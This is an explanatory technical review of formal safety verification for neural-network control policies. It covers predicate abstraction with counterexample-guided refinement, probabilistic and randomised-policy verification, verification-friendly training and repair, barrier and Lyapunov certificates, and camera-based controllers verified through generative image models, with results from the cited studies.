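To check for a transition, the verifier uses a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a list of constraints. The constraints require that s is in A, that the action leads from s to a state in B, that every neuron has the value the network would compute, and that the action's score is the highest. A general-purpose solver called Z3 can answer such queries exactly, but every ReLU adds an either-or choice. With Z3 alone, the method finished in only a few of the tests. The verifier therefore tries cheaper checks:

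1. It leaves out the network and checks whether the environment allows the transition at all.
2. It lets the state variables take fractional values, which makes the query suitable for Marabou, the network verifier from earlier sections. If there is no solution even with fractions, there is no transition.
3. If Marabou finds a solution in whole numbers, the transition exists. If it returns a fraction such as x = 2.5, the verifier splits the query into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 and runs Marabou on each.

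Splitting in this way gives exact answers without Z3, and it was only slightly slower than accepting fractional solutions.

The 2022 version needed a person to supply the predicates, and their number had a large effect on the running time. The method was fastest with an intermediate number, because having few predicates makes each block large and each query about the network hard, while having many makes the number of blocks grow very quickly. With many predicates, it could still be faster than ordinary predicate abstraction, because a policy visits only a small part of what the environment allows.

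Vinzent and colleagues tested four problems:

- **Racetrack:** a car must not hit a wall.
- **Blocksworld:** a policy stacks blocks and must not leave too many on the table.
- **8-puzzle:** certain tiles must stay out of certain positions.
- **Transport:** a truck must not cross a bridge overloaded.

The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The 8-puzzle has 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and counters for failed moves multiply that number. The Transport problem has more than 11.7 million starting states.

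Listing every state that the policy can reach took under a second on Racetrack but ran out of memory (4 gigabytes) on everything else. Bounded model checking, which adds a copy of the network to the query for each step, got no further than seven steps outside Racetrack in 12 hours. Policy predicate abstraction needs only one copy per query. It proved the Blocksworld policies safe, and in the 8-puzzle it proved safety from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states. On Racetrack it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, and by then the abstraction was no simpler than the real system.

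### Finding the predicates automatically

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added a CEGAR loop that starts with no predicates. An abstract path to an unsafe block can be spurious because it is impossible in the environment or because the policy would not choose it.

The verifier checks the environment first, since this doesn't involve the network. Suppose the path starts with x at most 4, decreases x by 1 twice, and then takes an action that requires x ≥ 3. This is impossible, so the verifier adds the predicate x ≥ 3 and works backwards to add the conditions needed earlier, which are x ≥ 4 before the second decrease and x ≥ 5 before the first. With these three predicates, the abstraction can track whether the last action will be possible.

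If the environment allows the path, the solver returns an actual sequence of states, and the verifier runs the network on each one. Suppose the path requires the action "left" in a state s with x = 2 and y = 5, but the network chooses "right" there. The abstraction must have included this step because of another state in the same block, called the witness, where the network does choose "left". Say the witness has x = 4 and y = 5. The verifier can now refine in two ways:

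- **Witness splitting** separates s from the witness. They differ only in x, so it adds the predicate x < 4.
- **Concretization exclusion** separates s from every other state, by adding x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3, y ≤ 4 and y ≥ 6.

In both cases, the verifier also traces the new conditions back along the path. Concretization exclusion was faster on 11 mostly easy problems, but witness splitting solved three more problems. Isolating one state at a time has the same weakness here as in the earlier example of a counter that visits only even numbers.

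The verifier tests only one sequence of states per path, so it may treat a path as spurious even though another starting state would make it real. The final answer is still correct, because a real violation remains in the refined abstraction and the verifier finds it before the loop ends.

### What the CEGAR version proved

The table shows the results with witness splitting and a limit of 12 hours (43,200 seconds) per problem. In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, moves can fail, and a counter records the resulting cost for each block or tile. "With costs" means that the policy takes these counters into account.

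| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks | safe, 255 s | safe, 281 s | safe, 5,934 s |
| 8 blocks | safe, 29,156 s | timed out | timed out |
| 8-puzzle | unsafe, 281 s | safe, 39,868 s | safe, 42,286 s |
| 4 blocks with costs | safe, 370 s | safe, 604 s | safe, 25,082 s |
| 6 blocks with costs | safe, 2,413 s | safe, 1,324 s | timed out |
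| 8 blocks with costs | unsafe, 169 s | timed out | timed out |
| 8-puzzle with costs | unsafe, 8,039 s | timed out | timed out |
| Transport | unsafe, 1 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1 s |

The verifier proved 14 of the 27 policies safe, found violations in six and timed out on seven. It first explores the blocks whose predicates agree most closely with the unsafe condition, which lets it find spurious paths and refine sooner. Without this search rule, it solved seven fewer problems.

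Vinzent and colleagues compared their tool with six algorithms in nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker. Five of the six can prove safety in principle, but none proved any of these policies safe. nuXmv found all six violations, and it was faster than the CEGAR tool on the three outside Transport but slower on the three in Transport. All six violations took at most four steps, which suits methods that unroll the system step by step. nuXmv has no built-in support for neural networks, so the researchers had to encode each network as ordinary constraints. The comparison therefore shows that these proofs need a solver designed for networks, but it doesn't show how the CEGAR tool would compare with another tool designed for them.

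The new predicates ignore the shape of the network's decision boundary, where its choice changes from one action to another. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to account for this shape in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*. Their verifier moves the witness's variables towards their values in s and uses Marabou to find which can change without affecting the network's choice. It then splits only on the others. This sometimes helped, but no variant was consistently best.

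### Policies that are safe because they are stuck

A policy in these experiments could choose an action that was impossible in the current state, such as moving a tile off the board. That ended the run, so the policy could not go on to reach an unsafe state. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, removed this loophole by making the policy take the highest-scoring action among those possible. They also ended each run at the goal, so violations after the goal no longer counted.

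Both 8-puzzle policies that the 2023 experiments had proved safe were unsafe under the new rules. The earlier proofs were correct, but a policy could satisfy the old safety property by getting stuck.

The new rule makes the queries harder because the solver must also consider which other actions are possible. Vinzent and Hoffmann simplified the queries, which made verification up to a thousand times faster than a direct implementation. They describe the result as close to the speed without the rule, which is true of some problems. But verifying the smallest 6-block policy took 22,756 seconds with the rule and 98 without it, and across Blocksworld the verifier solved four fewer problems with the rule.

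### Adding probabilities

A worst-case proof is impossible if an accident always has some small chance of happening. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) therefore extends the method to prove that, from every starting state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most some limit p.

Building the abstraction took only slightly longer than before. Counterexamples were the hard part, because one path to an unsafe state is usually no longer enough. A counterexample is now a set of such paths that all start in the same real state and whose probabilities add up to more than p. Suppose p is 0.5 and the abstraction contains two paths with probability 0.3 each, which together exceed the limit. If one path requires x = 1 at the start and the other requires x = 2, no real state has a failure probability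 above 0.3 from these paths.

The verifier therefore has to check whether the environment allows each path and whether the policy would follow it. It also has to check whether enough of the paths can start in the same state, first under the environment's rules alone and then under the policy. If they can't, the verifier adds predicates that separate the starting states. On eight problems it had to collect more than 10,000 paths for a single counterexample, and six of those runs exceeded the time or memory limit.

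Vinzent and colleagues added random accidents to the test problems, such as blocks dropping onto the table. Their tool narrows the failure probability to a range by testing different values of p, and stops when the range is at most 0.05 wide. It reached that width on 16 of 32 problems. In ten of these, the worst-case failure probability was at least 0.95. Among the other six, the range was 0.17 to 0.19 for a 4-block policy and 0.27 to 0.30 for a 6-block policy. On ten of the 16 unfinished problems, the tool narrowed the probability only to between 0.1 and 1.

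The lowest upper limit the method proved on any policy's failure probability was 0.19. The lower limit for that policy was 0.17, so the policy really was about that dangerous. The experiments don't show whether the method could prove the very small failure probabilities that a safety-critical system needs. Five leading probabilistic model checkers did far worse. Only Storm solved any of the problems, and it solved just one.

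### Policies that choose at random

All the policies so far always take the same action in a given state. Some policies instead choose actions at random, for example to be less predictable to an opponent. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify such policies over a fixed number of steps, in environments with continuous states where the policy is the only source of randomness.

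The network gives each action a score zⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ)

These probabilities differ from state to state, so one number can't describe a whole block. Bacci and Parker use an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. The verifier bounds each action's score over the block with a mixed-integer program. An action's highest score and the others' lowest scores give the upper end of its probability range, and the reverse gives the lower end. If one action scores between 1 and 2 and the only other action scores between 0 and 1, the probability of the first lies between e/(e + e) = 0.5 and e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. The verifier then assumes the most dangerous probabilities in every range to get an upper bound on the chance of failure.

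Wide ranges make this bound useless after a few steps. Suppose a block contains states where the policy takes a fatal action with probability 0.1 and others where it never does. If the system stays in that block for seven steps, the abstraction allows a failure probability of 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52, even if the real system visits only the harmless states.

The verifier therefore splits a block whenever the probability range for any action is wider than a chosen threshold. It samples 1,000 states in the block and makes the cut that best separates states with high probabilities from those with low ones. Like most branch-and-bound methods, this refinement doesn't use counterexamples.

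Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, with about three hours per run:

- **Bouncing ball, 20 steps:** The policy must keep a ball bouncing. With rectangular blocks, the failure probability was at most 0.63. With octagonal blocks it was 0, which proves the policy safe, and this took 33 minutes instead of 30.
- **Cruise control, 7 steps:** The bound ranged from 0.62 after 29 minutes to 0.031 after 152 minutes, depending on the shapes, the threshold and whether the verifier merged overlapping blocks.
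- **Inverted pendulum, 6 steps:** The bound was 0.057 after about 70 minutes. Octagons and finer thresholds timed out.

These were typically the longest horizons the tool could handle. The 2026 CEGAR method has no time horizon, but it requires whole-number states and a policy that doesn't choose at random, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies a similar approach to an aircraft collision-avoidance network with nine possible advisories. It divides the states into cells, uses a network verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell, and calculates the highest probability of a near mid-air collision that these advisories allow.

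### Where the methods stop

One limit is the number of predicates. Vinzent and colleagues say their 2023 tool can handle around 80 in practice, although the two 8-puzzle proofs used 123 and 128. In Blocksworld, adding blocks adds variables, which means more predicates. For the smallest networks, the proofs needed 19 predicates and 9 seconds with four blocks, 40 predicates and 255 seconds with six, and 64 predicates and more than eight hours with eight.

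The solver's time per query is a separate limit, as the 4-block policies with costs show most clearly. The smallest network needed 26 predicates and 11 rounds of refinement. The largest needed 29 predicates and 10 rounds, but took 68 times as long. Faster network verifiers might therefore help considerably. The 2022 paper suggested trying other verifiers and running queries in parallel, but the 2026 tool still uses Marabou. The abstraction doesn't depend on neural networks, and *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* applies it to policies made of decision trees, using a solver designed for them.

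Policy predicate abstraction needs a formal model of the environment, which more computing power can't supply. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists this need among the method's main restrictions, along with the need for access to the network's weights. The model has to specify when each action is possible and what it can do. Like any abstraction, it may include outcomes that never happen, as long as it includes every outcome that can. In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, the model is easy to write because the rules define the problem. Elsewhere, someone has to write the rules down and justify them, and the proof doesn't cover any outcome the rules leave out.

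## Can controllers be built so that they are easier to verify?

Engineers can make a controller easier to verify by designing it with verification in mind. Some methods train the network so that a verifier can bound it tightly, and others make it choose a single action for a whole region of states. Another approach trains a second function, called a certificate, that proves safety without following the system step by step. The gains can be large, but so far they have been seen mostly on systems with six state variables or fewer.

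### Training for tight bounds

ARCH-COMP's navigation benchmark shows how much training affects verification. A robot starts near (3, 3) and has six seconds to get within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates. It must avoid a square obstacle that spans 1 to 2 in each coordinate. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training. The table shows the verification times that Sasaki and colleagues report.

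| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s (640 pieces) | 22 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |

CORA could verify the ordinary controller only by repeatedly splitting the starting set. Set-based training made verification about 180 times faster with CORA but only six times faster with CROWN-Reach, so the benefit depends on the tool. The comparison covers just one controller of each kind, so chance in training may explain part of the difference between them. Still, the set-trained controller was easier to verify with all three tools.

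Ordinary reinforcement learning runs the controller on one state at a time. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) replaces each state with a small box containing every state within ε of it in each variable. The method passes this box through the network as a zonotope, as a verifier would, to get a set containing every action the controller could choose from the states in the box. The system takes the action at the centre of this set, and training penalises sets that are too wide.

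The method also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The critic's loss for one example is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε)·ln d

where c is the centre of the critic's output set, d is its width, y is the target value and η is a weight. The first term makes the estimate accurate, and the second makes the set narrow. The controller's own training combines the usual push towards higher reward with a similar penalty on width.

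If the box is 0.2 wide, a controller whose action changes five times as fast as the state produces actions that span a range of 1, while one whose action changes half as fast as the state produces a range of 0.1. The penalty is smaller for the second controller. A narrower range also leaves less excess for the verifier to carry into the next control step. Wendl and colleagues could verify their controllers for input disturbances up to nine times larger than they could for controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

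The penalty can also make the controller worse at its task. Minimising the penalty alone would favour a controller that ignores the state, because a constant action has no width. The weight η sets the balance between the penalty and task performance, and performance will probably drop most on tasks that need sharp reactions. The competition results show that both navigation controllers meet the specification, but they don't compare the controllers' rewards, so they don't show how much performance is lost. The loss can be large in image classification, where training for larger pixel changes made Kaulen's networks much less accurate.

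### Choosing one action per cell

A piecewise-constant controller divides the state space into cells and takes the same action everywhere in a cell. The verifier can find each cell's action exactly by running the network once on a single input. It then has to compute bounds only for the plant. It doesn't have to approximate ReLUs or split neurons, so the size of the network hardly matters.

For example, suppose the controller for the earlier plant x′ = x − u divides the range from −1 to 1 into four cells of width 0.5 and sets u to half the value at the cell's centre. The four actions are −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. States between 0.5 and 1 move to between 0.125 and 0.625, and states between 0 and 0.5 move to between −0.125 and 0.375. The negative cells mirror these. After one step every state is within 0.625 of zero, and after the next three steps the limits are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125.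 The enclosure then repeats, which proves that the state stays within 0.125 of zero from then on.

By contrast, the enclosure grew by half at every step when the verifier bounded the smooth controller u = 0.5x separately from the plant. But the smooth controller brings the state ever closer to zero, while the coarse one can keep it jumping between 0.1 and −0.025. A finer grid would reduce this error but add cells.

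### Trainify: refining the grid during training

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, choose the grid during training. Their network receives the lower and upper limits of a cell instead of the exact state, so it has two inputs per state variable and must give the same action throughout the cell. Training and verification alternate:

1. Trainify trains the network on a coarse grid.
2. For each cell the system can reach, it computes the action and encloses all the next states in a box. It adds a transition to every cell that the box overlaps.
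3. A model checker tests the resulting finite system against the required properties.
4. If a property fails, Trainify splits the cells where it failed and trains the network again on the finer grid.

One of the test problems is a car that has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. If p is its position, v its velocity and a the controller's action, the next position is p + v and the next velocity is v + a − 0.0025·cos(3p). Take the cell with p between 0 and 0.2 and v between 0 and 0.02, and suppose the network's action is 0.001 everywhere in it. The next position then lies between 0 and 0.22 and the next velocity between −0.0015 and 0.019. Calculating these ranges requires the network's output but none of its weights.

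The method follows CEGAR with two changes. It doesn't check whether a counterexample is spurious, because the abstraction no longer shows which exact starting state led to the failure. And each refinement changes the controller as well as the abstraction, so a violation may disappear because the new controller behaves differently.

Jin and colleagues tested six control problems with two to four state variables, using networks of various sizes. Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property. They also trained ordinary controllers for the same tasks, and Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes reachable sets, proved eight of the 16. This comparison overstates the difference, because Verisig didn't support the properties in six of the other cases, and in the remaining two the controllers violated the property in simulation, so it couldn't be proved.

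The verification times are clearer evidence that network size matters less for Trainify. When the hill-climbing car's network grew from 16 to 200 neurons per layer, Trainify's average time per round rose from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds, while Verisig's time rose from 45.5 to 3,709 seconds. Verisig was faster on one of the simpler systems, where it took 4.6 seconds to verify the smaller network and Trainify took 89. Jin and colleagues report that Trainify's controllers earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary controllers.

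### ReachECO: repairing individual cells

Retraining can introduce new failures in states where the old controller was safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) avoid this by changing the controller's actions in individual grid cells. Their controllers are digital circuits that learn by gradient descent, as neural networks do. The circuits round their inputs, which divides the input space into these cells.

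A repair often has to come several steps before the accident. If a car is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time, changing its next action won't help. The repair method, ReachECO, therefore works backwards from a failed proof:

1. It computes the reachable states forwards, splitting each box where it crosses the boundary between two cells.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, it looks for another action that has a safe continuation.
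3. If there is none, it goes back one control step and searches there for a continuation that is one step longer.
4. A solver combines the repairs, since each cell can have only one action, and prefers actions close to the original ones. The forward calculation then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

ReachECO also records the losing set, the regions from which no action can prevent an accident, so that it doesn't search them again. Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller ReachECO returns as repaired is safe for the time it has checked. That time is unlimited if the reachable set stops growing, as in the example with four cells. They also proved that the method always ends. If it tries every action and the solver has enough time, it finds a repair whenever there is one it can confirm with its enclosures.

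Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks:

- **Adaptive cruise control:** ReachECO repaired all five controllers for unlimited time, in 19 seconds on average, when full braking was the only alternative action it could try. The repairs raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so safety didn't come at the expense of performance here.
- **Spacecraft docking:** It made all three controllers provably safe until they docked. For the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The docking problem in ARCH-COMP remains open because it concerns a different controller.
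- **A car avoiding an obstacle:** The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The violation may have been spurious, but the repair removed it either way.

Knowing the losing set in advance cut ReachECO's average time in the cruise-control task from 19 seconds to 2. With the same knowledge, a method that retrained the controller on its failures took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of the cells, compared with 8% for ReachECO. Without that knowledge, the search takes a lot of computation when the controller has to act long before the accident. ReachECO could handle 11 alternative actions when the cars started at most 30 metres apart, but not when they started 100 metres apart, because it then had to search 11 or more steps ahead.

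### How the number of cells grows

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of pieces does in input splitting. The docking figures imply a grid of more than 330 million cells for four state variables, or about 135 intervals per variable. A grid that fine for the 12-variable quadrotor would have more than 10²⁵ cells. The docking proof was possible because the verifier visits only the cells the system can reach. But for a set of states with some width in every dimension, the number of cells it overlaps still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

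Refinement has the same problem, so Trainify splits only the variables that appear in the failed property. If the car has to reach a certain position, for example, Trainify splits the position but not the velocity. This saves cells but may not help much if the loose bounds come from the velocity. Kresse and colleagues also name higher-dimensional systems as the most important challenge for their method.

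### Proving safety with one step

A certificate avoids both the grid and the step-by-step calculation, because the verifier only has to check how its value changes in a single step. Write g(s) = F(s, π(s)) for one step of the closed loop. A barrier function h then has to satisfy three conditions:

- h(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state s in S₀
- h(s) < 0 for every bad state s in B
- if h(s) ≥ 0, then h(g(s)) ≥ 0

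These conditions prove safety for all time by induction. The value of h is at least zero at the start, and if it is at least zero at one step, it is at least zero at the next. It therefore never becomes negative, so the system never enters a bad state.

Take a car that drives towards a wall at speed v, with d for the distance that remains and b for its strongest deceleration. The function h = d fails the third condition, because a fast car can be in front of the wall now and hit it a moment later. The function

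h = d − v²/(2b)

subtracts the braking distance. If the controller brakes fully, the remaining distance and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant until the car stops. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore never hits the wall. If b is 5 metres per second squared, a car at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres, so h is positive at 50 metres and negative at 30.

A Lyapunov function V can also prove that the system settles at a target state s*. Its value is like an amount of energy that the system keeps losing:

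- V(s*) = 0
- V(s) > 0 for every other state s
- V(g(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(s), for some κ between 0 and 1

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, V falls to less than 1% of its starting value after 50 steps. V can also be used to prove safety. If V is at least ρ in every bad state, a system that starts with V below ρ can never reach a bad state, because V never increases.

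In practice, the verifier checks these conditions only inside a box X, so it must also check that the system can't jump out of it. Li and colleagues combine these requirements into one condition that α,β-CROWN can check by branch and bound. The condition is that, for every s in X, either V(s) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(s) and g(s) is in X.

### Training a certificate

People can sometimes derive a certificate from the physics of a system, as with the braking distance. For more complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to be the certificate. Abate describes the usual method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), as a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a candidate on sample states, and the verifier looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and retrains the candidate.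 The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

CEGAR refines the abstraction when a counterexample is spurious, and leaves the controller and the property unchanged. In CEGIS, a counterexample is a real violation of the certificate's conditions, but the system may still be safe. The violation shows that the candidate certificate is wrong, so the learner changes it. Many methods also train the controller in the same loop. The learner may never find a valid certificate, even if one exists.

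Li and colleagues point out that CEGIS often needs a carefully chosen starting network and can produce networks that are hard to verify. Certified training addresses this by using the verifier's bounds as the training objective. It divides the region into boxes, computes a lower bound on the safety margin in each, and adjusts the network to push that bound above zero. If training can't do this in some box, the method splits the box. For a drone moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one from CEGIS.

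*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) improves the search for violations instead. A gradient-based attack finds isolated points and may miss violations elsewhere, so the learner may call the slow exact verifier too early. The new method uses randomised decision trees to find whole regions where violations are likely, and takes training examples from them. An exact verifier still provides the final proof.

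They trained certificates with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs for five systems. The table shows averages over three training runs. "Coverage" is the share of safe states that the certificate includes. A state counts as safe if a simulation from it stays safe for 100 steps. "Earlier method" is the same loop with a gradient-based attack.

| System | State variables | Coverage | Total time | Final proof | Earlier method, total time |
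|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 108 s | 2.6 s | 219 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 95% | 1,287 s | 52 s | 5,793 s |
| Small racing car | 4 | 62% | 1,729 s | 9 s | timed out |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45% | 1,970 s | 5 s | 8,326 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 1,732 s | 70 s | 7,955 s |

Finding the certificate took most of the time, and the final proof never averaged more than 70 seconds. Another drawback is that the certificate for the cart and pole covers less than half of the states that appear to be safe.

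In these proofs, the verifier analyses a ReLU network that imitates the closed loop, instead of analysing the loop's real equations. A proof applies to the real system only if the network matches those equations exactly within the certified region or the proof includes a margin for the network's error.

Clement and colleagues also used the racing car's certificate as a safety filter. At each step, the filter predicts the car's next state under the planned action and switches to a backup controller if that state would be outside the certified region. If the car is already outside the region, it brakes. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time without the filter and never with it. The backup controller crashed in four runs on its own, although the certificate covers it. The verified model keeps the free space on each side of the car constant, while the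 simulation had obstacles, a steering delay and other disturbances.

### Does a certificate only move the problem?

One drawback is that the verifier now has a second network to analyse. Abate acknowledges that the burden of proof shifts to finding the certificate. The verifier must also check the certificate over its whole region, whereas a reachable-set calculation begins with a small set of starting states.

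The exchange can still be worthwhile because the verifier has to consider only one step, so errors can't build up across steps, and the proof covers unlimited time. Checking that V decreases involves one copy of the controller, one of the plant and two of the certificate (for the current state and the next). Engineers can choose a certificate much smaller than the controller.

They can even design the certificate so that some conditions hold automatically. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compare several such designs. One of them turns an ordinary network N into

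V(s) = ReLU(N(s) − N(0)) + ε·‖s‖₁

where the target state is 0, ε is a small positive number and ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state variables. Whatever the weights of N, V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The verifier then has to prove only that V decreases. Ledesma Martin and Pauli used this approach on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system.

Their proofs leave out a small region around the target, where the decrease becomes too small to verify. For example, suppose the target is zero, the plant is x′ = x − u, and the verifier can only bound u to within 0.1 of 0.5x. It can then prove that x moves closer to zero if |x| > 0.2, but not if |x| ≤ 0.2. Under some further conditions, such a proof shows that the system gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it converges to the target.

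Splitting remains the main obstacle in higher dimensions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a GPU-based branch-and-bound verifier and tests it on six systems. According to the paper, the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually make verification intractable. Using a small network doesn't remove this difficulty. The 275-parameter drone controller that most tools failed on at VNN-COMP needs a proof of this kind.

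## What happens when the controller sees through a camera?

Every controller discussed so far receives the plant's state as a short list of exact numbers. Many real controllers receive a camera image instead. Researchers have verified a few of these, but only after replacing the camera with a model of it, so each proof covers only what that model allows.

The standard example is a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures from a camera on its right wing. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, set out to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. In each time step Δt, the state changes to

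p′ = p + v·Δt·sin θ
θ′ = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

where the speed v is 5 metres per second, the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 metres, and φ is the steering angle. The network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule sets φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, where p̂ and θ̂ are the estimates. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 metres off centre and pointing 10 degrees further away, the steering angle is −8.1 degrees, which turns the aircraft back.

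The network reads a colour picture reduced to 8 × 16 = 128 grey pixels. As with the photographs in earlier sections, these are too many inputs for the verifier to split.

The verifier needs the set O(s) of images that are possible in state s. If it lets any image appear in any state, the property is false, and a faster verifier would not help. For example, a picture taken from the left edge of the runway makes the controller steer right, so if that picture could appear at the right edge, the aircraft would leave the runway. Nobody has a formula for O(s), because the image also depends on things like lighting and skid marks. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) write in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might meet. The robustness properties in earlier sections cover only slight changes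 to the pixels of one photograph, so they don't cover a shadow across the runway.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues approximated O(s) with a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). They trained it on 10,000 pictures taken in a flight simulator, at random positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The cGAN's generator turns a state and some random numbers into an image, and its discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training improves both, so the generated images become more realistic.

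The generator G receives p, θ and two latent variables, z₁ and z₂. The latent variables stand for whatever the position and heading don't determine, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. If C is the controller's network, the joined network

h(p, θ, z₁, z₂) = C(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

has only four inputs. The pixels are now hidden values inside it, and the verifier can treat it like any other network with few inputs.

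Katz and colleagues made two compromises. Most verifiers could not handle their first generator, which was convolutional, so they trained a simpler network with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs to imitate it. They also found in their first verification results that extreme latent values often produced distorted images, so they narrowed the range of each latent variable from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8].

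They then divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high. A version of DeepZ with branch and bound found the smallest and largest steering angles for each cell, over all its states and all latent values. The verifier used these angles and the plant's equations to compute the transitions between cells, as Trainify does.

The resulting finite abstraction gave two proofs. The first shows that the aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts on it with a reasonably small heading error. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, probably because it can't turn in time. The second proof covers an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead. After 16 seconds of taxiing, the set of reachable cells has shrunk to a small region around the centre and stops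 changing, so the aircraft stays there indefinitely. Some of these aircraft may leave the runway briefly before they reach that region. An aircraft pointing 10 degrees towards the edge drifts sideways at 0.87 metres per second, so if it starts 10 centimetres from the edge, it crosses it in about a tenth of a second.

The latent variables can change freely from one step to the next, so the proof covers every sequence of generated images.

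### Composition and unrolling

As in other closed loops, the abstraction loses accuracy in two ways. It discards how the steering angle depends on the state within a cell, and it rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces the first error by analysing the generator, controller and plant together (composition). It reduces the second by joining several control steps into one calculation before rounding (unrolling).

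Their first attempt at composition added the plant's equations to the network as another layer and ran α,β-CROWN. It failed because the verifier's initial range for the steering angle was so wide that the tangent became infinite. They succeeded with nnenum, which calculates the exact outputs of a ReLU network and tracks which inputs produce them. They then replaced the plant's equations with linear ones plus a bound on the error.

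The table compares their methods with the original one on the taxiing aircraft. Computing times are totals for all cells, scaled to a single machine.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final region | Final region reached after | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not given |
| Composition, one step | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
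| Composition, two steps | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

Unrolling a second step made the final region 37% smaller but took 77 times as long. Each extra step adds another copy of the network and two more latent inputs. All three methods prove that the aircraft ends up near the centre, so the extra accuracy didn't change the verdict here. But when Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells to save time, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

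### A braking car with a larger network

Cai and colleagues also verified a car that has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The plant has two state variables, distance and speed. The generator takes the distance and four latent variables and produces 32 × 32 pixel images. One version uses convolutional networks, and the other adds transformer layers and colour images, which have 24 times as many pixel values as the images in the taxiing problem.

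One study divided the states into 10,000 cells and simulated 5,000 runs from each to find cells that can lead to a crash. It then tried to prove the remaining cells safe.

| Controller | Unsafe in simulation | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 actions per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
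| Convolutional, 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 per second | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

The zero in the first row is an effect of the grid. Each cell is 60 centimetres long, but a car at 0.3 metres per second moves only 1.5 centimetres between actions. Some of the next states lie just inside the neighbouring cell, so the abstraction lets the car advance a whole cell. Over repeated steps, even a nearly stationary car can reach the obstacle in the abstraction. With fewer actions per second, the abstraction rounds the car's position less often, so the effect is smaller. The controller that acts five times per second is slightly less safe in simulation but much easier to verify, though its proofs don't apply to the one that acts more often.

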